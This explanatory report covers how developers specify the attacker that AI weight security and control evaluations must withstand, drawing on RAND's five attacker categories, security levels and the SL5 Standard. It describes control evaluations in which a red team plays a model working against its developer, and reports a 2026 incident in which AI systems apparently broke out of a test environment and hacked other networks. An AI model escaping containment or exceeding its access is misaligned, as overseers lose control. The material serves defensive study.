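# Specifying the assumed attacker for AI model weight security and control evaluations

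## What it means to specify an attacker, and why AI developers do it

Developers of advanced AI models have to keep outsiders, and sometimes their own staff, from stealing the models. Another concern is whether their safeguards would hold if a model itself began to work against them. Before anyone can design or judge a defence against either threat, they must decide what the attacker can do. The assumed adversary is the attacker a defence has to withstand, described by its resources, skill, starting access and aim. It is one part of a threat model, a statement of what needs protection, from whom, and the routes by which harm could occur.

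### What a stolen copy gives the thief

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. They are expensive to produce. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND used an estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

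The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND does not expect this to delay a thief for long. Many employees have to know the architecture, an engineer can memorize it and leave with it, and a thief might work it out from the weights.

A copy escapes the developer's restrictions because most of them are applied outside the model. Customers use a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) through a service that the developer runs or supervises, where the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests or close accounts. Someone running a copy of the weights does not have to use that service. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does change the weights themselves, but Bengio and colleagues report that people who hold the weights can undo this with further training. The developer also cannot recall a copy once others have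 it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that stolen weights would pose much the same risks as weights a company had published on purpose, possibly with none of the mitigations, and that the stolen model would probably be more capable.

### Why "secure" needs an attacker

The claim "our weights are secure" is neither true nor false without a specified attacker. RAND sorts attacking operations into five categories, from amateurs to the most capable states, and defines five matching security levels. It also listed 38 attack vectors, which are general routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, and asked experts how feasible each would be against an average technology company with ordinary defences. Eight of the 38 were rated likely infeasible for the three weaker categories and likely feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. A company that blocked the other thirty but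 left those eight open could fairly call its weights secure against the weaker attackers, but a well-funded state might still steal them.

Developers could not credibly promise to stop every attacker either. RAND points to severe breaches at US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security.

Specifying the attacker helps a company's security team decide what to spend money on and gives testers something to imitate. RAND argues for making the specification public so that outsiders can assess developers' safeguards. Several developers have policies that tie the strength of their safeguards to what a model can do, and outsiders cannot assess such a policy unless they know what the safeguards are meant to withstand. If one security team has an odd view of who is likely to attack, the consequences could reach well beyond that company. RAND also acknowledges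 that companies have information they cannot responsibly publish, so a public specification will usually be less detailed than the one the security team uses.

### The fields of a specification

A full specification has seven parts: who attacks; with what people, money and time; from what starting access; with what aim; what counts as success; over what period; and which attackers are outside the defence's scope.

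A label such as "criminals" or "a state" does not specify an attacker well by itself. RAND gives each of its five categories a title, but tells readers to treat the title as an example and rely on the definition beneath it. Attackers differ in funding, expertise, headcount, infrastructure and existing access, and RAND knowingly combines these into one scale on which each category can do everything the lower ones can. Funding is a particularly unreliable measure because an attack tool may cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has a stock of such tools pays far less for one more use. A specification may therefore need to state what the attacker already has, including whether it holds any zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed.

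An insider is an attacker who starts with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, though policies differ on whether the staff of partner companies count. A case from April 2026 shows why policies need to define the term. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, members of a private chat group gained access to the model on the day it was announced, using the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic. If a policy covered "outsiders" and excluded "insiders" without defining either, it would be unclear whether it covered that group.

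The same case is also relevant to specifying the attacker's aim. The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks, which did not require the weights. RAND limits its study to theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and excludes sabotage and misuse through ordinary customer access, which require other defences.

Success is hard to define. In RAND's ratings, an attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if other steps must follow. That rule is sensible for comparing routes, but it would be a severe test of a whole defence, since a company may accept a breach of its outer defences if the inner ones hold. The ratings also concern a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds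 is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5 per cent chance per attempt, twenty attempts give about 64 per cent. Real attempts are rarely independent (a defender who catches the first one may close the route), but a specification that requires stopping every attack in a year is still much stricter than one that requires stopping a single attack.

The period also matters because descriptions of attackers go out of date. RAND's scores are experts' estimates of what was feasible at the time, and RAND expects the feasibility of some routes to change substantially.

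The last field separates attackers the defence should stop (in scope) from those it is explicitly not guaranteed to stop (out of scope). RAND's analysis, for example, mostly assumes that a state attacker is a foreign country trying to copy the weights in secret. RAND writes that a company whose own government uses its intelligence services against domestic targets would find securing the weights significantly harder than the analysis implies.

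### A human thief and a misaligned model

In weight security, the attacker is a person or organisation inside or outside the company, while in a control evaluation it is the AI model. A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold if the model were working against its developer. A red team of people or other models plays that model's part, so the testers don't need a model that is actually working against its developer. The red team's affordances are what it, or the model it represents, may know, access and do. They serve the same purpose as budget and starting access in the description of a human thief.

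Both examples in the table are invented, numbers included.

| Field | Weight security | Control evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | A criminal group outside the company | The company's own coding model, played by a red team |
| People, money and time | Ten people working full time, $1 million | The skill and computing power the model has in normal use |
| Starting access | The public internet, with no passwords and no help from staff | The code and tools the model needs for its daily work, plus a general description of the safeguards |
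| Aim | A copy of the weights to sell | A hidden flaw in the company's software |
| Success | A complete, working copy leaves the company's systems | One flaw reaches the finished software unnoticed |
| Period | Six months | 1,000 coding tasks |
| Out of scope | States; employees | A model with a human accomplice |

Giving the criminals a contractor's password, or hiding the description of the safeguards from the red team, may reverse the verdict on the same defence. A pass shows only that the defence held against the attacker assumed in the test.

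The two uses also depend on each other. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), a paper on how a developer might argue that a model is not covertly pursuing its own aims, points out that arguments from control assume the control measures are always on. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without those measures. The paper therefore lists human insiders, "AI insiders" and nation-states together as adversaries.

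A model could also attack the computers it runs on. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on more than twenty industry leaders, officials and experts to rank what the field should do next. Its list of the most cost-effective projects places specifications for red-teaming calibrated to particular adversaries second, and threat models for AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, which is a reason for some caution about the red-teaming ranking.

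Events have supported the second. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Associated Press). The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. A month later, *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that the systems had also penetrated OpenAI's own network and reached hundreds of stored secrets. Until then, a specification with the developer's own model in the first field could seem purely hypothetical.

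### The public record of weight theft

RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model's weights leaked and could not be taken back. It cites press accounts of a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and of a leak that the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed in January 2024.

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented instance of model weight theft as of December 2025, though they note other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. Their finding is consistent with RAND's only if a leak does not count as theft, so a careful specification also has to define theft.

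No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of weights between that report and early December 2026, but there have been several related incidents. The chat group that got into Claude Mythos Preview reportedly did so by guessing where the model was located (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The reports describe people using a running model, which is access a company can shut off, although the headline's "leaked" suggests that a copy got out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on the July break-in reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models the company hosts. Federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging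 Conference Room*). If the allegation is true, it is an insider case, but the engineer was after confidential talk about OpenAI's technology rather than weights.

The hardest case to classify dates from September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other companies of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The campaigns they describe involve millions of requests to the American models, which a company can make without access to a weight file. RAND still lists distillation among its 38 routes because its scope covers mimicry as well as copying. The campaigns therefore count as attacks on weights under RAND's definition of the aim, but not under the definition in the invented example above, which requires a complete copy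 to leave the company's systems.

The lack of a confirmed theft is more reassuring about some attackers than others. If a thief published the weights or sold them widely, the theft would probably be discovered, so the lack of confirmed cases is fair evidence that this has seldom if ever happened to a leading closed model. It is poor evidence about theft by states. RAND reports that the most advanced hacking groups mostly go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates of the danger based only on detected cases would therefore be systematically too low. For this reason, RAND based its categories largely on expert judgement, including interviews with 32 people from government, the security industry and the AI companies.

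## RAND's five attacker categories and five security levels

The five categories of attacking operation and the five security levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), the RAND study used in the previous section. The study first defines the categories and lists the routes by which someone could get at a model's weights. It then estimates how likely each category of operation is to succeed by each route, and uses those estimates to work out what a company would need to stop each category.

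### The categories, OC1 to OC5

OC stands for operational capacity: the people, skill, time, money and existing resources behind one attacking operation. The table condenses RAND's definitions.

| Category and title | People | Time | Budget | Existing resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
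| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for an insider, access to sensitive resources |
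| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State resources, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades |

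The figures are upper limits. OC3 covers operations up to about as capable as ten experienced professionals with $1 million. A hypothetical group of thirty people with $3 million exceeds that limit, so a company worried about such a group should prepare for OC4, even though the group has less than a third of OC4's maximum budget. Such in-between cases are probably common, because the budget limit rises a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and again from OC4 to OC5. Nevo and colleagues call the categories thresholds along a continuum and advise readers to choose the best fit, then adjust their defences where the attacker they expect differs from it.

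RAND classifies operations, so one organisation can mount operations in several categories. A capable hacker group's operation belongs in OC2 if it attacks many targets indiscriminately, but may belong in OC3 if it concentrates on one. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, made the same point about states in the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that OC4 operations are the most that most countries can manage, but are day-to-day work for a few. He compared OC4 operations to a country's army and OC5 operations to its special forces.

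This is also why the definition overrides the title. Suppose a government protected a criminal gang from prosecution and let it use the government's interception systems. A defender should treat the gang's operations as OC4, because legal cover and interception are OC4 resources, even though the gang would still be a cybercrime syndicate, which is the title of OC3.

Each category includes the capacities of those below it, so a company preparing for OC4 has to prepare for criminals and amateurs too. The OC4 definition doesn't mention insiders, but OC3 includes them, so the company should also assume that an OC4 operation may have an employee's access.

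OC3 includes both insiders and criminal syndicates, which is odd because an insider, such as a senior member of the research team, starts with the access that a syndicate has to gain. Nevo and colleagues grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, even though the necessary measures only partly overlap. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris another reason, which is that a defender should expect both to get past its first line of defence, the insider by starting behind it and the syndicate perhaps by having zero-days.

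Nevo also used a calculation in the interview to show why the number of people with access matters. In his example, a company gives 50 employees full read access to the weights and is 98 per cent confident that any given employee would not steal them. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. Nevo doubted that any chief executive could be that confident in each of 50 people.

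### How RAND scored the attack vectors

RAND's team included an attack vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. It also included vectors that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely to work, and a few that several experts testified to without public evidence. This testimony let the team include some advanced methods that only certain states use. The resulting 38 vectors fall into nine categories.

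The feasibility estimates came from the 32 interviewees (31, according to the study's conclusion). Fourteen worked at leading AI companies and four more had previously worked at one. Six were information security specialists in government national security roles, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. Few people outside government know what the most capable states can do, so the OC5 scores probably depend heavily on a handful of interviewees.

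The experts first gave estimates, then commented on drafts, and finally discussed the scores in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the team encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the team set each published score by judging where opinion centred instead of calculating a mean. The team also disregarded claims that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that an attacker category could not do something its members had already done. This probably raised scores more often than it lowered them, because a single known case can disprove a claim that an attack is impossible but not a claim that it is easy.

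Each score is on a scale from 1 to 5 and represents a band of probability. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60 per cent, 4 means 60 to 80 per cent, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. To make sure that the experts were all answering the same question, RAND fixed several conditions:

- The score is for a single operation.
- The victim is an average technology company with only widely available security, equivalent to SL1. If the attack consists of defeating a particular defence, the victim has that defence.
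- The chance covers whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the cost and risk.
- The attacker is whichever actor in the category is most capable of that attack.
- The score is for feasibility at the time of the study.

The scores assume a victim with only basic protection, so a 4 for OC4 does not mean that a state has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success against an AI company with strong security. An attacker may also score low on an attack it is able to carry out. For example, a state might be able to use force against a company's building but decide that the political consequences were too severe.

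The scores probably assume the most capable actor in each category, because the experts received fuller definitions during the discussions that specify this. However, in a note beneath the scores, Nevo and colleagues describe them as the chance for an "arbitrary actor" in the category. The two readings could give very different numbers for OC3, which combines hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees.

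RAND calls an attack feasible if it scores above 1. The next table counts the vectors that are feasible by this test in each category, based on the published scores.

| Category of attack vector | Vectors | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
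| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI-specific | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **All vectors scoring above 1** | **38** | **10** | **15** | **29** | **37** | **38** |
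| **Vectors scoring 5** | | **0** | **0** | **2** | **9** | **20** |

The number of feasible attack vectors rises most between OC2 and OC3, by 14. None of the five vectors that work through people, which RAND calls human intelligence, is feasible for a lone professional (OC2), but three are feasible for OC3 and all five for OC4.

Only one more attack vector is feasible at OC5 than at OC4, but the number with a better than 80 per cent chance of success rises from nine to twenty. A company that can resist ordinary state operations and wants to resist the most determined ones would therefore face almost the same vectors, but attackers who are much more likely to succeed with them.

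### From scores to security levels

General frameworks for digital security had been moving from fixed levels towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. Nevo and colleagues think this is reasonable when an organisation is mainly risking its own money. They chose fixed levels for AI developers because companies left to themselves can differ widely on what good security requires, and a theft could harm people outside the company.

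| Level | Attacks a system at this level should stop | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Can likely stop them |
| SL2 | Professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Can likely stop most of them |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Can likely stop them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Can likely stop most of them |
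| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions (OC5) | "Could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them |

The wording is weakest at SL5, which requires only a plausible claim. None of the definitions attaches a number to "likely", so two companies could both claim SL3 when one means a 60 per cent chance of stopping a syndicate and the other means 95 per cent. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reviewers gave one developer half marks for quantitative security thresholds, although its policy referred to RAND's levels. They accepted that RAND defines the attacker in numbers, but wanted a probability in place of "likely". They also objected that the policy promised security only "generally aligned" with SL2.

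RAND also lists security measures for each level, which it calls a benchmark. It places a measure against a particular vector in the lowest level whose matching attacker category scored above 1 on that vector. For example, if a vector scores 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 from OC1 to OC5, measures against it belong in SL3. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also needs the measures from SL1 to SL3.

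Under this rule, a company would have to counter ten vectors at SL1, five more at SL2, fourteen more at SL3, eight more at SL4 and the last one at SL5. That makes nine vectors that are feasible only for the two strongest categories. Nevo and colleagues give slightly different figures, eight in their analysis (the figure used in the previous section) and "about a dozen" in their summary. The eight may leave out the one vector that becomes feasible only at OC5.

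The threshold in the rule matters more, because a score of 1 allows up to a 20 per cent chance of success. A company could follow the rule and take no specific measure against an attack that would succeed one time in five, although other measures might stop it anyway. RAND revised the benchmarks over several rounds of consultation instead of applying the rule mechanically. The revisions accounted for how measures work together and for the possibility that some would fail, so a reader could not reconstruct the benchmarks from the scores alone. The benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

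A security level is an outcome, such as stopping OC3 operations, and its benchmark is a list of measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for that outcome. Nevo and colleagues write that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They are more useful for finding weaknesses. A company that consistently falls short of the SL3 list probably hasn't reached SL3, but a company that has completed the list may still have a gap particular to its own systems. Extra work in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, because even excellent protection against unauthorised code, for example, won't stop someone who walks into the building.

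The benchmarks also have to work in the very different settings RAND considered: training, research, a company's own use of the model, public access over the internet, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises.

SL2 does not cover insiders, although Nevo and colleagues call them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could therefore truthfully claim SL2 even if a single employee could steal the weights. SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. Its benchmark includes measures against both employees and outside criminals, so a company that has prepared only for outside criminals has not reached SL3.

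When RAND published the study, Nevo and colleagues judged that no one could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, which is the goal of SL5. They thought the necessary measures might take about five years and that developers would probably need help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since set out detailed requirements for SL5.

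According to Irregular's page on *Securing AI Model Weights*, the second author, Dan Lahav, is chief executive of that red-teaming company, and the study recommends that developers hire outside red teams. He therefore has a commercial interest in this recommendation. But it is ordinary advice in computer security, so his interest is a reason to discount the study's emphasis on it only a little.

### One operation and many

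RAND's rule has a weakness when attackers can make repeated attempts. A vector with a 5 per cent chance of success scores only 1, so the rule does not call for a countermeasure, but in the previous section's invented example, a 5 per cent chance on each attempt became about 64 per cent over 20 attempts. To keep the chance of any success in 20 independent operations down to 20 per cent, each operation would need a chance of only about 1.1 per cent.

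Repeated attacks probably matter more for some categories than for others. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that defenders see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks every year. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though RAND does not estimate how many would target any one AI company. OC5 operations are rare by definition, because only a handful of each country's operations get that priority.

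The definition of SL4 has the same weakness, because it requires a system to stop only most OC4 operations. If ten such operations targeted a developer in one year and its defences stopped nine, the system would fit the definition, but a state would have the weights. A developer that wants no theft over a year needs a stricter target than RAND's SL4.

In another respect, the scores make theft look easier than it is, because RAND counts a step towards the weights as a success and a complete theft may require several steps. If a theft takes three independent steps and each has a 60 per cent chance of success (invented figures again), the chance of completing all three is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. A company therefore cannot estimate how likely it is to lose its weights from a single score. It also needs to know how many attempts to expect and how many steps each would require.

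### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

The experts' views converged much more for OC1 to OC3 than for OC4 and OC5. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that this was because defenders have more evidence about the lower categories. They see so many attacks by amateurs and lone professionals (OC1 and OC2) that they can be very confident about those groups. They have seen fewer OC3 operations, but enough for a decent understanding. Nevo said there is "huge uncertainty" about OC4 and OC5.

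Experts also agreed more about some types of attack than others. Their opinions varied little on the four categories of ordinary computer security attack: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls and bypassing them. They disagreed widely about attacks involving physical access, supply chains, human intelligence, and nontrivial access to data or networks, which academic researchers seldom study or only a few attackers can attempt. Most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were or would become.

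These disagreements affect how the scheme separates states from other attackers. Of the nine vectors that are feasible only for OC4 or OC5, seven are in the categories where opinions varied widely, and an eighth is AI-specific. RAND's published table doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, because it gives only one number for each vector and category. If two experts thought an attack nearly impossible and two thought it nearly certain, the score could be the same 3 as if all four had agreed on even odds. A security team should treat a 3 for OC1 as much more reliable than a 3 for OC5. Nevo and colleagues think it prudent to assume that the scores may underestimate the threat.

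The experts' views on defences followed the same pattern. They largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. Some wanted the SL3 benchmark to be slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, and others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

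Nevo rejected both extremes in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, although he described the optimistic one as the view that standard industry practice, which is weaker protection than SL3, is enough. He thought past breaches had clearly refuted that view. Against the pessimists, he said that states have failed to get some information they wanted. This is a reasonable argument against "impossible", but, as Nevo acknowledged, it leaves a very wide range of views between the extremes.

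The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to damage productivity, collaboration and company culture. Experts were sharply divided over how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that a company could not secure them without cutting the number drastically, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Nevo's calculation about 50 trusted employees supports the first group only if those employees can read and copy the full weights. The study suggests that companies could ease the conflict by giving most staff restricted access that lets them use a model but not copy it.

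### What a single scale leaves out

RAND's scale assumes that skill, staff, money, time and infrastructure increase together. They often do, but a rich amateur or a brilliant hacker with no money is hard to place. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing an attacker by six separate attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. The paper, a master's project at Tsinghua University, concerns people who might misuse openly released models to build weapons or attack computers, not people who might steal weights. Zhang wants evaluators to commit to an attacker profile before they run a test, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plans before a trial.

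Separate attributes would describe unusual attackers more accurately, but it would be harder to build security levels on them. Just three grades for each of six attributes would give 729 (3⁶) possible profiles, too many to write a benchmark for each. Zhang's six attributes also omit existing access to the target, which is what makes an insider dangerous. A reasonable compromise for weight security would be to start from RAND's category and list where the expected attacker differs from it.

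The scores also date from 2024, and Nevo and colleagues marked seven of the 38 vectors, including all five AI-specific ones, as likely to change very quickly. Later evidence suggests that the scores for the weakest attackers are already too low. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents available in April 2026 could complete hacking exercises with no active defenders that people using 2025 chatbots had almost never managed.

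AI agents also make the category definitions ambiguous. RAND defines OC1 partly by the attacker's resources (one person, several days, $1,000) and partly by the operation's capability, since it includes anything "comparable" to that person's efforts. The two descriptions used to match. If an amateur with $1,000 can now use AI agents that do the work of several professionals, a defender could keep the operation in OC1 and raise the OC1 scores, or move it to a higher category and leave the scores unchanged. Either way, a company at SL1 or SL2 has more to fear from people with few resources than it did in 2024. A policy that relies on the categories should specify which reading it uses.

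The study covers only the theft of model weights, so a company that reaches SL4 for its weights has not shown that it can prevent a state from tampering with a model, interrupting its service, or stealing the training data or source code. Nevo and colleagues recognised these problems as important but left them to later work.

### The extension to algorithmic insights

RAND took up one of the omitted problems in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) adapted the scheme to protect algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques, methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include a new model design, a way of improving a model after its main training, and a more efficient way to run it.

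Insights are harder to protect than weights because they can exist in code, documents and employees' memories all at once, and an employee might give away an important one in a short conversation. A company can keep weights on guarded servers, and the files are so large that copying them takes time and may attract attention. But a stolen insight is less immediately useful, because a thief who has a training method still needs computing power, data and engineers, while one who has the weights can run the model right away. An amateur might obtain an insight that only a large company or state could exploit, and then sell it.

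Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five operational capacity categories and the nine categories of attack vectors. They identified 44 vectors, most of them from the 2024 study and six of them new. Several were feasible even for OC1, mainly because they depend on mistakes by the company's own people rather than the attacker's technical skill. The experts they consulted were most worried about human intelligence gathering, including from employees who reveal too much in casual conversation or at conferences.

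The evidence is weaker than for weights. Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. They answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible, and the team combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. In the 2024 study, a score of 3 meant a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success, but a converted score of 3 could mean that about half the experts thought the attack feasible. Scores from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

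The new study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match OC1 to OC5. It renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weight security, to avoid confusion. Each insight level includes the measures of the same-numbered weight level and adds others, most of which restrict who can know what. A company may choose different levels for the two assets, such as WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. Combining WSL2 with ISL4 would make little sense, since ISL4 includes the WSL4 measures and someone with the weights can work out some of the insights behind them.

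The measures become much more burdensome at the top levels. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good ordinary practice, but ISL4 includes strict rules on international travel and remote work, and ISL5 includes on-site living quarters. The experts again agreed about the lower levels, but they split over physical security, partly by profession. Many with an intelligence background considered the advanced measures essential against states, while some from conventional computer security doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. The experts mostly accepted that strong measures were needed and would greatly reduce productivity, but they disagreed about whether particular companies had insights valuable enough to justify that loss.

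Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework conditional rather than prescriptive. It describes the security a company would probably need if it wanted to protect a certain insight from a certain category of adversary. The security levels in the 2024 study also do not specify which models need which protection. A developer can use RAND's work to estimate what it would take to stop an OC4 operation, but the developer or a government still has to decide whether the model needs that protection.

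## The SL5 Standard and the strongest state attackers

Developers and governments have to decide early whether a model will need protection at RAND's top security level, because a company cannot quickly obtain a secure building, chips with new security features or a vetted workforce. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft that Lisa Thiergart and five co-authors released in March 2026, describes the work a company would have to start years ahead.

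All six work on the SL5 Task Force, a project within a US non-profit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A technical group of about 100 people contributed, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Thiergart and her co-authors thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but note that these people do not necessarily endorse the whole document. They therefore had advice from people who know how states operate and from companies that would bear the costs.

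### The attacker and the assets

The standard takes its attacker almost word for word from RAND's definition of OC5. The table compares the two specifications on the seven fields from the first section.

| Field | RAND's SL5 (2024) | *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The most cyber-capable institutions, in their top-priority operations | The same |
| People, money and time | The equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, up to $1 billion, several years | The same |
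| Starting access | State infrastructure, and access developed over decades | The same |
| Aim | To copy or mimic the weights | To steal, alter or disable models, research, software, inputs or outputs |
| Success for the defence | A plausible claim to stop most such operations | "Could plausibly thwart" such operations |
| Period | No fixed period of protection | No fixed period of protection |
| Out of scope | Sabotage; misuse through ordinary customer access | No attacker listed, but measures specific to misaligned models wait for later versions |

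The main change is in the standard's aim. It protects "covered models", the models that a company itself decides need SL5. It also protects a model's inputs (which an attacker could poison), its outputs (which an attacker could use to imitate it), and research and software that could help a rival build something comparable. For all of these it has three objectives: confidentiality (an attacker cannot read or copy the asset), integrity (an attacker cannot alter it) and availability (an attacker cannot stop the owner from using it). The defence should therefore also stop a state from secretly damaging a model without copying anything.

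The SL5 Standard has this wider aim because it considers an AI company close to fully automating its own research. It cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. The standard argues that, at that stage, a model is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for what customers pay to use it, and that rival states have strong reasons either to acquire the model or to deprive the company of it.

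In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) argued that sabotage would matter even if China caught up with US developers. If automated research accelerates very quickly, a company that loses time to sabotage at the wrong moment might never recover its position. She said nobody knew whether the critical delay would be days, weeks or months. A weaker version of the argument doesn't depend on that estimate. A state that already has a comparable model gains less from stealing another, but it can still gain from damaging a rival's.

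Most of the draft's measures concern copying and tampering, while availability, the third objective, comes up mainly in advice about having several suppliers. The draft also lets a company choose its building requirements according to whether it is mainly worried about theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, stolen research and models acting on their own. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard while preparing for attackers with different aims, so a company that says it is building to SL5 should also say which aims it is preparing for.

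### Starting with what takes longest

Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare. They fall into five areas:

- Networks: isolation from outside networks, with stricter isolation for systems that handle the weights directly.
- Buildings: construction and access rules adapted from those for US intelligence facilities.
- Machines: security features inside the AI chips themselves.
- Personnel: vetting, monitoring and a requirement that two people approve critical operations.
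- Supply chain: checks on suppliers, hardware and any data that comes in from outside.

Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard adds requirements to an existing catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which many high-security organisations already use. It leaves most other necessary controls to later versions, so a company that met every requirement in version 0.1 would not yet have reached SL5.

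The SL5 Standard starts with the measures that take longest to implement, to preserve what it calls optionality. It aims for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to operate at SL5 now. Chip security features need an early start because they take years to develop, and a company has to agree them with the manufacturer while the chip is still being designed.

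The task force's activation target is three to six months on the Institute for Security and Technology's page about the task force, but one to three months in the institute's staff profile, *Lisa Thiergart*. A company has to recognise the danger at least as far in advance as activation takes. According to the task force page, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 on the default path.

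The option has another weakness. By definition, an OC5 operation can last for years and use access that a state developed over decades, so it may begin long before a company activates SL5. Stricter rules in 2029 would not retrieve weights that a state copied in 2028, and they might not reveal an employee it had already recruited. Some protections probably have to operate from the first day of construction. The standard reflects this for hardware, where it calls for chip makers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture.

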